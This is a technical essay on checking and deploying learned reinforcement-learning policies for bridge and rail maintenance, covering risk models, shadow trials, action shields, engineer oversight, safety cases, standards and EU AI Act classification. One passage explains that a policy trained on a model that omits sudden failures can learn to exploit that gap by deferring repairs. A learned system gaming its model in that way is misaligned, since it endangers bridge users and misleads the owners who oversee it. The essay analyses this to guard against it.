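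The collapse rate of 10⁻⁴ is only an example, and data from a small network of bridges can't provide a better figure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 bridge-years without a collapse, which would be 10,000 years for three bridges. Pennsylvania has 30,000 to 32,000 bridges, so it accumulates that many bridge-years in one year, but a statewide average is a poor estimate of the risk for a bridge with foot-wide holes in its legs.

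The average can also hide a few very dangerous bridges. Suppose 2% of bridges contain sensitive steel and each of these has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, while the others never fail suddenly. The average yearly chance of failure is again 10⁻⁴, and the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen bridges fails within 20 years is still about 0.6%. But a bridge known to contain the steel has a 9.5% chance of failing in that time. Finding out which bridges have it would do more for safety than any change to the yearly repairs.

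If sudden failure is more likely in worn bridges, the policy does affect the risk. Suppose the yearly probability of sudden failure is 10⁻⁵ for a bridge in good condition, 10⁻⁴ in fair condition and 10⁻³ in poor condition. A bridge that stays in good condition for 20 years has a 0.02% chance of failing suddenly. One that spends eight years in good condition, eight in fair and four in poor has a chance of about 0.5%, or about 24 times as high. Gross's original model leaves out this difference as long as the bridge recovers before its condition reaches 0.

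### Floods and unfinished repairs

Gross's three bridges cross the same river, but in his model each one deteriorates independently. Suppose a severe flood occurs in 1% of years and destroys each bridge with a probability of 5%, so that each bridge has a yearly chance of 5 × 10⁻⁴ of failing in a flood. The table compares these bridges with three that have the same yearly risk but fail independently.

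| Over 20 years | Independent failures | Shared floods |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bridge fails | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| All three fail in the same year | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 40,000 |

The result for "any bridge fails" would hardly change, and would even look slightly better. But a town that depends on these crossings would face a risk of losing all three that is 10,000 times as high as the independent model suggests. The tester therefore has to add both the flood and a formula for losing all three bridges. Gross's runs also end at the first failure. They would have to continue to show what happens if a second bridge fails before the first reopens.

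Repairs that don't happen are easy to add to the Good–Poor–Failed example. The table gives the risk for a bridge that starts Good.

| What happens to the repairs | Failure within 20 years |
|---|---|
| The owner carries out every one | 9.6% |
| Each has a 10% chance of being skipped that year | 13.1% |
| One bridge in ten never gets any, the others get all | 16.3% on average |
| The owner carries out none | 76.8% |

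The third row is closer to what happened at Fern Hollow, where the city skipped the same repair year after year. If repairs in the model are skipped at random, a neglected bridge gets a new chance of repair every year, so the model understates the risk. To represent lasting neglect, the modeller has to add a variable that records which bridges the owner is neglecting.

### Rechecking, and recording what stays outside

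The tester should first run the unchanged policy on the enlarged model to see how much the earlier result depended on leaving out these events. The policy can then be retrained if different maintenance choices could help. A direct transition to 0 adds no new ratings, so this check should take little longer than before. A hidden yes/no variable for each of three bridges could multiply the number of states by up to eight, which could lengthen a 51-second check to perhaps seven minutes. Gross's definitions already allow for such variables, because his policy acts on an observation that may differ from the true state.

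Some hazards will stay outside the model because nobody can give them a reasonable probability, or because yearly maintenance is the wrong way to deal with them. The owner should record each hazard, the control that covers it, and the person responsible.

| Hazard outside the model | Control |
|---|---|
| Design error in a joint | Recalculate the strength of every critical part, including gusset plates |
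| Construction materials on the deck | Have an engineer approve the loads before work starts |
| Sensitive steel that inspectors cannot see | Monitor the bridge continuously and limit the weight of vehicles |

Saxony uses the last of these on another Elbe bridge, at Bad Schandau. Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Infrastruktur und Landesentwicklung (2025) describes continuous measurements on the bridge and regular police checks to enforce the weight limit. In the ministry's statement, Marx says the measurements would reveal any damage immediately. A safety argument for a maintenance policy could include such a control only while someone keeps it running.

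### Whether conventional planning does better

Planners who use condition thresholds leave out the same events, so it would be unfair to reject a learned policy for omitting them. Both American bridges had been at the common repair threshold of 4 for ten years or more when they collapsed. Professional guidance omitted the gusset plates long before anyone trained a neural network to plan repairs.

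An explicit model also makes an omission easier to find. Gross states his limit on yearly deterioration in one sentence, and an engineer who disagrees can change it and compute a new failure probability. At Fern Hollow, investigators learned only in an interview after the collapse why the engineer had left the legs off the list of critical parts.

But the list was just as explicit. The inspection plans included diagrams without the legs from 2011 until the collapse, and nobody corrected them. Writing down an assumption helps only if someone who knows the structure reads it and has the authority to change it.

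Training can also make an omission more harmful. In Gross's model, putting off the repair of a bridge rated 2 or higher carries no immediate risk and earns a higher reward that year. Training on this model can therefore produce a policy that lets bridges deteriorate further than an engineer would accept. A fixed repair threshold can also be wrong, but nobody has optimised it to exploit the missing failures. An owner who wants to compare the two should test both on the enlarged model, where waiting can lead to failure.

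## Trial operation, limits on actions and human approval

After a policy passes its checks, the infrastructure owner still has to decide how to use it, with little experience to draw on. There appears to be no published case of an agency letting reinforcement learning choose its bridge, road or rail repairs, but the search was limited. It did not cover roads, power grids or water mains separately, and it would have missed unpublished pilots.

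### Real data, simulated decisions

Agencies have supplied data, money and advice for research in which the policy acts only in a simulator. In *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Arcieri, Duthé and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from ten years of Swiss Federal Railways measurements around Zurich. They trained a policy on 52 track sections of 150 metres each, then "deployed" it on 1,016 sections, also simulated. The policy's costs there were 18% lower than those of optimised condition thresholds.

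*Deep reinforcement learning-driven life-cycle management of bridge and pavement systems* (Bhattacharya, Saifullah and Papakonstantinou, 2024) applied Pennsylvania's rules and costs to 30 bridge decks. In 5,000 simulated histories, the learned policy cost 24% less than the state's procedure (the paper gives 32%, which is how much more the state's procedure cost). *Risk-Based Multi-Threat Decision-Support Methodology for Long-Term Bridge Asset Management* (Ghavidel, Du and Kameshwar, 2024) describes an FHWA-sponsored planning tool that covers ageing and earthquakes. Thangeda and Ornik (2024) worked with two US Army Corps of Engineers employees on *InfraLib*, a simulation framework tried out on real road networks. TUM plans to demonstrate its methods on gas and road networks but reports no results yet.

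Reinforcement learning is used in live water treatment. In Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, a program from RLCore adjusts the dose of treatment chemicals throughout the day, and Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports a 13% reduction in chemical use. According to Amii's *From Research to Reality*, RLCore's technology is active at three water and wastewater sites. The application closest to maintenance is cleaning filter membranes. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* claims a 25% gain in permeability over ten months, which may postpone a $3 million replacement. Ten months is too short to show whether the membranes last longer.

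Success in dosing is weak evidence that a similar policy will succeed on bridges. A program that changes a dose every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year and can measure the effect of each one soon afterwards. A bridge policy makes only one round of decisions a year, and some of the effects take a decade to appear.

Other kinds of AI are closer to daily use in infrastructure agencies, but they only inspect or advise. Seoul has tested a device that estimates whether a bridge deck's concrete is coming loose from the sound it makes when struck. Its results agreed with conventional inspections at 106 of 107 points, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses* (2026). The German rail operator DB InfraGO uses a program that suggests changes to train movements every minute, but staff make the final decision, according to Trackopedia's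 *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*.

### Replaying old records

A low-cost first trial is to give the policy each past year's records and compare its recommendations with what the owner did. This *historical replay* finds practical faults, such as failing to handle a missing rating or recommending work on a bridge the owner has already demolished. The replay needs usable records. Oklahoma's transport department and its contractor spent about six months preparing 30 years of inspection data for an AI platform, according to IT Brew's *How Oklahoma Department of Transportation got 30 years of inspection records ready* (2026).

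Replay cannot show whether the policy would have done better than the owner did. If the policy recommends repairing a bridge in 2012 that the owner left alone, and the bridge was Poor by 2016, nobody knows what condition it would have been in after a repair. The tester can estimate this with the deterioration model, but the estimate is subject to the same possible errors as any other simulation. The tester can also look at similar bridges that the owner repaired, but the owner may have chosen those because of damage the ratings didn't capture.

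Statisticians can correct for this when the owner's past choices were partly random and the probabilities are known. For example, if a lottery had selected one in four Fair bridges for repair, they could count each repaired bridge four times. This correction doesn't work if the owner never repairs Fair bridges, because there are no repaired ones to count.

The problem grows with time because one different decision changes what follows. If the policy and the owner have a 90% chance of agreeing on a bridge each year, only 35% of ten-year histories contain no disagreement. For three bridges together, the figure is about 4%.

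Replay is a better test of the deterioration model than of the policy. Arcieri and colleagues took one of the 52 track sections and fed its actual maintenance history, including a renewal after seven years, into their simulator. The measured condition stayed within the spread of 100 simulated histories throughout. The result is more convincing because the section was not used to build the model, but a model with a very wide spread would also pass.

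A stricter test would use all 52 sections. Measuring them twice a year for ten years gives about 1,040 readings per indicator, and a forecast band meant to contain 90% of those readings should miss roughly 100. The model is overconfident if the band misses 300, and its forecasts are too vague for planning if the band misses none.

### Running beside the planners

In *shadow operation*, the policy makes recommendations from current data while human planners decide as before. The planners should record their decisions before they see the policy's recommendations, to keep their judgments independent. The owner can then study the disagreements.

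In the Pennsylvania simulation, the learned policy left 8.4% of bridges in poor condition on average, compared with 12.3% under the state's procedure. But on the National Highway System, which includes the most important routes, it left 3.7% of deck area in poor condition, compared with 0.3% under the state's procedure. Both of the learned policy's figures are within the limits Bhattacharya and colleagues set, but an engineer might reasonably object to the higher share of poor deck area on the National Highway System.

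A few years of shadow operation are too short to measure the rate of rare failures. Observing 100 bridges for three years gives 300 bridge-years. If each bridge had the yearly risk computed for Gross's policy, 6.0×10⁻⁴, there would be an 84% chance of seeing no failure. With ten times that risk, the chance would still be 16%. The planners also still choose the repairs during shadow operation, so a trial without failures is evidence about their decisions, not the policy's.

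The owner can learn more from disagreements by randomly choosing which option crews carry out when engineers find both acceptable. If the policy's choice cut the yearly chance of a drop in rating from 10% to 5%, a trial with about 155 bridges in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after three years. A trial this large would be feasible for a state but not for a town. It would measure wear rather than collapse.

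### Blocking risky actions

The owner can limit the policy's choices before they reach real bridges, most simply by setting a fixed range. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes a program that changes doses only "within operator managed guardrails". The Swiss railway simulator also has fixed rules. Six months after a renewal, the policy can only do nothing, and the simulator renews any section past its safety threshold regardless of the policy's choice.

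A *shield* can also calculate which actions are too risky. The Good–Poor–Failed bridge example illustrates this, with a patch added as a hypothetical cheaper option for Poor bridges. The owner wants to keep the three-year failure probability of a Poor bridge at or below 12%.

The calculation starts with the lowest risk achievable from next year on, when two years remain. This risk is 0.5% for a Good bridge and 5.75% for a Poor one. The shield then combines these figures with the immediate effects of each action. For a patch, the resulting risk is 0.08 + 0.52 × 0.0575 + 0.40 × 0.005, or 11.2%.

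| Action on a Poor bridge | Good next year | Poor next year | Failed next year | Lowest three-year risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 6.3% | allows |
| Patch | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 11.2% | allows |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 24.6% | blocks |

If the policy chooses to do nothing, the shield substitutes the allowed action that the policy scores highest, or refers the decision to an engineer.

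This shield can allow a series of actions that are each within the risk limit but together exceed it. The 11.2% figure is based on the assumption that the safest action follows the patch, but the policy may patch again. A second patch passes the same test at 10.6% and a third at 8%, yet a policy that patches every year has a three-year risk of 14.6%, which is over the limit.

A running allowance closes the gap. After the first patch, the shield works out how much of the 12% remains for a bridge that is still Poor:

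$$0.08+0.40\times0.005+0.52\,r=0.12\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx 7.3\%$$

A second patch would exceed this allowance, so the shield forces a repair instead. The owner should still rebuild the induced chain with the shield included and compute the total risk, because blocking actions also changes how the policy spends its budget.

A shield inherits the errors of its model. If a patched bridge's true probability of failure in the first year is 0.12, the true risk of patching is 15.0%, but the shield computes 11.2% and allows patching. If an inspector rates a Poor bridge Good, the shield allows the policy to leave it alone. Calculating with the worst values in each range helps with uncertain rates. Protecting against wrong ratings and hazards missing from the model requires limits that do not depend on the model, such as closing any bridge that fails a load calculation.

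### When no safe action is affordable

The owner needs a fallback for cases where every affordable action exceeds the limit. Gross's simulator does no work on any of the three bridges when the policy picks work that costs more than the budget. For example, if two bridges are Poor and the budget covers one repair, a policy that picks both repairs leaves both bridges unrepaired.

| Response | Chance that at least one bridge fails within a year |
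|---|---|
| Repair both (unaffordable) | 9.75% |
| Repair one | 24% |
| Do nothing | 36% |

If the policy requests two bridge repairs but the budget covers only one, automatically doing nothing would be the most dangerous response available. A better fallback would repair the more important bridge and restrict or close the other until there is money to repair it. The shield can also act earlier, by including the budget in its calculation and blocking optional work that would use up the money for an urgent repair.

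"Do nothing" can also hide a problem inside a single bridge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Infrastructure Maintenance Planning* (Hamida and Goulet, 2023) uses one policy to decide from the bridge's overall condition whether to maintain it. If that policy chooses no maintenance, none of the bridge's parts receives work, and no further policy is used to assess their individual condition. A bridge with one badly corroded leg could look acceptable overall, so the fallback should send any bridge with a part in critical condition to an engineer.

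### What the engineer needs

IT Brew quotes Lance Underwood of Oklahoma's transport department, who wants "decision support, not decision replacement". For a yearly repair plan, that means an engineer can judge each recommendation and change it. The engineer needs to see the ratings and their dates, the estimated chance that they are wrong, and the cost and risk of the next-best action. The display should also show whether a shield or a budget rule replaced the policy's choice, and list the hazards the model leaves out.

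Hamida and Goulet criticise earlier learned policies because nobody could plot where the policies switch between actions. Their method makes this possible, with plots based on a bridge's condition and how fast it is deteriorating. An engineer could then see that a bridge is just short of the repair boundary and ask for a closer inspection.

Engineers also have information the policy lacks. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the vendor's chief executive gives the example of a football game that will raise the load on a plant. A bridge engineer may know that a neighbouring bridge will close next summer. The engineer must be able to correct a rating, change or postpone a repair, and close a bridge at any time, whatever the policy recommends.

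Human approval is a weak safeguard if the engineer accepts nearly every recommendation. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people without explanations overrode 40% of wrong advice and 30% of correct advice. An engineer who did the same with 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, would catch two errors and reject about 29 correct recommendations. A quarter of the advice in that experiment was wrong, and people who rarely see an error may override less advice overall, including wrong advice.

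An owner can measure how reliably engineers catch wrong recommendations by planting some in the review and removing them before any work order goes out. If an engineer catches all 20 planted errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the engineer detects at least 86% of errors of that kind.

Overrides also change the system that the tester verified. Gross's chain contains 27,856 of the model's 156,579 states, so his policy never reaches the other 82% on its own. An engineer who orders one expensive repair could move the system into one of those states, and the 3.55% figure does not cover what the policy does from there. Ghavidel and colleagues say that their policies are robust to "potential human override", but any such result depends on how the simulated engineer behaves.

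The tester could estimate override rates from the shadow trial and add them to the chain. Alternatively, the running allowance could also apply to the engineer's choices. The model's risk limit then holds whoever chooses, provided at least one allowed action always fits within the allowance. An engineer with good reason to break the limit should still be able to, but only with a written reason and a new check.

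### When to check again

Once the policy is in use, the owner should compare observed deterioration with the model's forecast and decide beforehand how large a difference requires a new check. Suppose an owner has 300 untreated Fair bridges and inspects half of them each year, so each report covers two years. The model predicts that 3% of Fair bridges become Poor annually, or 5.9% in two years. The owner should expect about nine of the 150 bridges inspected each year to have become Poor, and a count of 16 or more would trigger a new check.

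| True yearly rate | Expected newly Poor bridges per year | Chance of a trigger in one year | Chance of a trigger within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (the model is right) | 8.9 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 11.8 | 13% | 34% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 39% | 78% |
| 6% | 17.5 | 68% | 97% |

The trigger would probably catch a doubled rate within two years, but it would take much longer to catch a rise to 4%. A lower trigger would react faster and cause more false alarms. The calculation assumes accurate ratings and independent bridges. If inspectors often report Fair bridges as Poor, the expected count has to include those errors.

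Sixteen newly Poor bridges out of 150 would suggest a yearly rate of about 5.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%. The tester would put that range into the model and recompute the failure probability. Until the result is known, the owner could return to the previous planning rule or have engineers review every bridge the policy recommends leaving alone.

Sensors can shorten the wait. In *Integrating Inspection and Monitoring Data for RL-Enhanced Sustainable Life-cycle Management*, Lei, Dong and Frangopol build deterioration models from inspections and update them with sensor data, though they note that few owners could afford sensors on every bridge. Each update produces a model that nobody has checked the policy against, so it makes sense to collect updates and recheck the policy at fixed dates.

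Other changes should trigger a check without waiting for a count:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New budget or repair prices | The same policy on a model with the new figures |
| New flood or climate projections | Hazard probabilities, then the policy and its shield |
| Retraining | Everything, including a new shadow trial |
| Use on another network | Deterioration rates, and whether the network resembles the one used in training |

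The last row matters for policies like the Swiss one, which can run on new networks without retraining. Arcieri and colleagues caution that this may fail if the new network is laid out very differently, for example as a dense grid instead of long lines.

All of this depends on a log, which should record for each decision the ratings the policy received, the versions of the policy and model, the policy's original choice, any change the shield or the engineer made and why, and the date crews finished the work. Without completion dates, the owner can't tell which bridges went untreated or interpret the count of newly Poor bridges. If a coin toss decided between two options, the log should record that too, because those are the cases the owner can use in a later replay to learn what the other choice would have done.

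## The safety case, the standards and the law

After an owner has checked a policy, tested its inputs and run it alongside the planners, somebody must decide whether the results are good enough. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, that person usually reads a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a stated use in a stated environment.

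A safety case needs an argument because no single result proves as much as an owner wants. Gross's 3.55% is evidence that his policy meets a 5% limit in his model. Concluding that the real bridges are safe enough takes several more claims, such as that they deteriorate no faster than the modelled ones. A safety case sets out each claim next to its evidence, so a reviewer can challenge one claim without rejecting the rest. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

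### Six stages

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case alongside the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "pedestrian". A maintenance policy learns from a simulator instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, under the name AMLAS-RL. The last column below applies its stages to the three bridges.

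| Stage | What the teams produce | For the three-bridge policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | The policy answers for slow deterioration, and engineers answer for design errors and overloading |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can test | A formula with a probability limit and a period |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and verification | A simulator with a source for each deterioration rate |
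| 4. Model learning | A trained policy, a development log and internal test results | Several training runs, and the reason for choosing one network |
| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team | The exact check, repeated with wrong ratings and faster deterioration |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of errors | Shadow operation with the owner's database, budget rules and engineers |

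If a stage turns up a problem, the developers return to an earlier one.

Most of the adaptation is in stage 3, where Imrie and colleagues apply the AMLAS criteria for datasets (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) to the simulator. For bridges, a relevant simulator gives the policy ratings as old as those it will receive in use, and an accurate one has realistic deterioration rates. A balanced simulator includes bridges in poor condition often enough for the policy to learn what to do with them. A complete one includes bridges that start at a rating of 5 as well as 7.

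A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it, so they cannot tune the policy to pass. Gross trained and checked his policy himself, which is normal for a research paper, but a reviewer of a safety case would want someone else to choose the tests.

AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the owner has to justify it in a wider safety case. A policy could therefore pass all six stages of AMLAS against a 5% limit that nobody can justify.

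### A vehicle that failed

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The area contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. The 20-step limit on time in unsafe zones came from a hazard workshop, which found that longer exposure could damage the goods.

| | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starts near the obstacle (250 trials) | Model checking |
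|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed every general test but missed two of the three requirements when the vehicle started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that development should go back to stage 3. Without these targeted trials, the vehicle would have gone on to deployment.

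Their decision is right, although the evidence on reaching the goal is weak either way. The 57.6% success rate comes from 144 successes in 250 trials, and a policy with a true rate of exactly 60% would do that badly or worse about one time in four. The 60.4% rate from 5,000 trials is also inconclusive, because a policy with a true rate of 59.5% would do at least that well about one time in ten. In a safety case the developer has to show that the requirement holds, so a doubtful result counts against the policy.

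The model checking also adds less than it seems to. The verification team built its Markov chain by counting transitions in 5,000 simulated trials. Each state includes the remaining energy, which falls at a constant rate and so shows how much time has passed. In a chain like this, the computed probability of reaching the goal equals the share of trials that reached it. If 400 trials pass through a state and 100 of them go straight to the goal, the probability of taking that route is 400/5,000 times 100/400, or 100/5,000. Unless the team rounded the energy to coarser steps, the 60.4% is 3,020 successes out of 5,000. Gross's chain instead takes its probabilities from a written model, so his check covers histories that no simulation produced.

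The requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on every mission, but the results are averages. If three missions in four spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fourth spends 47, the average is 15.5 and a quarter of the missions break the limit. Saifullah's 20-year averages have the same weakness.

### The right answer to the wrong question

The printed formulas contain a more basic error. Imrie and colleagues define a variable *m* that equals 2 when the vehicle has hit the obstacle and 3 when it has reached the goal, but they write the success requirement as P[*m* = 2] ≥ 0.6 and the collision requirement as P[*m* = 3] ≤ 0.1. Read literally, the formulas are satisfied only by a vehicle that crashes at least 60% of the time and reaches its goal at most 10% of the time.

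A model checker would evaluate these formulas without an error. It would show the vehicle failing both, with 5.8% and 60.4%, and the arithmetic would be correct. The paper's results are labelled correctly, so the swap is probably only in the printed text.

This swap is easy to notice because a good policy fails. A swap that makes a bad policy pass could go unnoticed for years. Such a mistake is easy to make with bridge data, because a low number is bad on the US rating scale but good in the newer element data. A modeller who mixes up the two scales could label the best elements "failed". A simple safeguard is to check each formula on a policy that never repairs anything. If that policy passes, the formula or the model is wrong.

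### A safety case for three bridges

The main claim might be that, if the owner uses this version of the policy to plan repairs on these three bridges and an engineer approves each plan, the probability that any bridge reaches rating 0 within 20 years is below 5%. This claim depends on at least six others.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is strict enough | Reasons for the 5%, comparison with the present planning rule | The owner closes a bridge before its condition reaches 0 |
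| The policy meets the limit in the model | Exact check of the induced chain | Crews do what the simulator does when the money runs out |
| The deterioration rates fit these bridges | Inspection records, with a range for each rate | The records include every repair |
| The result holds when ratings are wrong | The same check with inspection errors | Inspectors don't repeat the same error every year |
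| Other controls cover failures outside the model | Load calculations, steel tests, sensors | Somebody acts on the findings |
| The owner will notice if a claim stops being true | Decision log, yearly count of newly poor bridges | The owner pays for new checks |

Gross's study provides evidence for the second row. He does not claim to have built a safety case, and he could not fill in the third row because his rates are artificial.

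The main claim fails if any of the six does. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is 74%. Doubt about the model also limits how small a failure probability anyone can claim. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case a bridge would have a 50% chance of failing. The overall failure probability is then 0.95 × 3.55% + 0.05 × 50%, or 5.9%, so the policy misses the limit even though it passed the exact check. For a main bridge, the stricter JCSS target allows a failure probability of 0.03% for three bridges over 20 years, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a model error would be enough to exceed it.

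Repeating the exact check therefore adds little to this safety case. Collecting repair records or testing the steel would add more, because most of the doubt is in those rows.

An owner could also make the more modest claim that the policy is no more dangerous than the rule it replaces. Hawkins and colleagues list comparison with an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria. An error in the deterioration rates would affect the results for both the policy and the rule, so it would partly cancel in the comparison. It could still hurt the policy more, because the policy was trained on those rates.

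Hawkins and colleagues also let other safeguards reduce what the developers have to prove about the network. A rule that closes any bridge below a certain load capacity makes the network's mistakes less dangerous and is much easier to check than the network. They also count human oversight as a safeguard, but warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.

### Standards for functional safety

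A standard could spare the owner much of this work by setting how much evidence is enough. Such standards exist for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also sorts AI techniques by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. But it is a technical report (TR), which ISO and IEC use to provide information. Their rules don't allow technical reports to contain requirements, so there is nothing in it to comply with.

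A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements, which a technical specification (TS) can contain. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. In April 2026 the third part was still a committee draft, which can change after national standards bodies comment, so an owner can't yet write the complete set into a contract.

Even then, the policy would have to count as part of a safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, applies to electronic systems that carry out such functions. A program that prints a list of repairs once a year doesn't control any equipment, and people decide whether to act on the list, so the standard probably doesn't apply to it. It could well apply to a system of sensors and barriers that closes a bridge automatically, which is a more conventional safeguard.

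The standard's failure limits would also be hard to apply. Its lowest safety level allows a function that runs continuously at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A failure rate suits a relay, which wears out, but a network that leaves the wrong bridge unrepaired has not broken down and will make the same choice whenever it receives the same ratings. IEC 61508 treats such faults as design errors, which developers have to prevent through careful methods, and those methods depend on a person being able to read the program.

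Railways have their own standards. EN 50126 covers reliability and safety over a railway system's whole life, EN 50129 covers safety cases for signalling, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. A tool that plans track renewals can affect a signalling safety case even though it is not signalling software, because such cases often depend on maintenance conditions. For example, if the safety case for a signalling system assumes that crews inspect every insulated joint four times a year, a policy that saves money by inspecting twice a year would break that condition, even if its own results were good.

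Rail companies in the EU and Britain must also decide whether a technical, operational or organisational change is significant for safety. If it is, an independent body has to assess how they managed the risk. Using a learned policy to plan maintenance could count as a significant change, and this assessment may be the closest such a policy can get to an outside review today. The assessor would judge the company's risk management for that one change and would not approve the policy for use elsewhere.

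### What the bridge owner must do anyway

US bridge rules place duties on the owner whatever software produces the plan. The owner has to inspect on schedule, calculate how much weight each bridge can carry, post weight limits, follow up critical findings, and close any bridge with a live-load capacity below three tons. If a learned policy recommends skipping an inspection that is due, the owner has to reject the recommendation.

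A separate federal rule deals more directly with planning. It requires each state to keep a risk-based asset management plan for the National Highway System and to use bridge management software that forecasts deterioration, compares life-cycle costs and recommends a programme of work. A learned policy could be part of such software. The rule specifies what the software must do but includes no test of whether its recommendations are safe.

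ISO 55001, the international standard for asset management, applies to any kind of infrastructure. It requires an organisation to set criteria for its decisions, manage risks, keep suitable data, and audit itself. An owner can have its management system certified. The certificate would show that the owner has a procedure for approving a policy, and an auditor might ask to see the procedure at work, but nobody would compute a failure probability.

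| Document | What it applies to | Does it certify a learned maintenance policy? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information on AI and functional safety | No, it has no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in connection with safety functions | Not yet, and probably not an advisory planner |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic systems that carry out safety functions | No, but it may cover automatic closure |
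| EN 50126, EN 50129, EN 50716 | Railway systems, signalling and software | No, but related safety cases may fix inspection intervals |
| US bridge rules | The owner's inspections, load ratings and plans | No |
| ISO 55001 | The owner's management system | No, the certificate covers the organisation |

No published standard appears to provide for certifying a learned maintenance policy. If a vendor advertises a "certified" planner, the certificate probably covers the company's quality or asset management system.

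### The "safety component" test in EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. For infrastructure, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Rail is not on that list, but an AI system used in rail can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products under EU rail law.

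The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. A system used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

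A maintenance policy could fit either description. Its provider might sell it as a way to save money, but a bridge can fail if the policy keeps leaving it out of the plan. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are the most detailed interpretation of the test so far, and they offer support for both descriptions.

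Paragraph 184(b) includes AI that detects a need for maintenance or inspection if leaving the work undone may directly endanger the structure and people. In its road examples, however, the European Commission excludes predictive maintenance that is one precaution among several, because the infrastructure can operate safely without it. *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's help page for the Act, similarly excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

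The Commission classifies AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, although it describes that system as an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button. So the number of safeguards doesn't fully explain its classifications. The difference seems to be how directly the system protects the bridge. An undetected overload can cause an immediate collapse, while a missed repair usually leaves time for someone else to notice. At Fern Hollow, people noticed the missed repair for years, but it still led to the collapse.

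### An advisory planner and an autonomous one

What matters under the draft is therefore what happens to an urgent repair that the policy leaves out.

| How the owner uses the policy | What happens if it omits an urgent repair | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks optional work, and engineers handle urgent repairs separately | The engineers repair or close the bridge anyway | Not high-risk |
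| It proposes the whole plan, and an engineer approves it | The engineer may not notice | Unclear |
| It orders all the work itself | Nobody repairs the bridge | High-risk, if the other conditions hold |

An engineer's signature does not determine whether a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within a high-risk use, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. An owner in the middle row could make the first row's result more likely by having engineers list urgent repairs before they see the policy's plan. If the owner later dismisses those engineers to save money, the same software may become high-risk.

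The draft also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system directly protects the structure and could prevent the harm. Weight sensors that trigger a closure would be a strong backup against overloading, while a second program that uses the same inspection ratings would be a weak one, because both programs would miss a rusted plate that the ratings didn't reflect.

To count as high-risk in this area, a system must also be used by an organisation that its government has designated as critical under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Two neighbouring road authorities could therefore use identical policies on identical bridges, and only one would have to meet the high-risk rules. The vendor may not know which one, since a designated owner does not have to disclose its status and can instead require compliance in the purchase contract.

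The vendor's own documents also affect classification, because the European Commission judges intended purpose from the instructions, marketing and technical documentation together. A vendor cannot easily tell regulators that a policy only optimises budgets while telling buyers that it keeps bridges from failing. A safety case arguing that the policy keeps the failure probability below 5% is therefore also evidence that the policy has a safety purpose. Leaving the argument out would be a poor response, because the second route to classification depends on what happens when the policy fails, whatever its documents contain.

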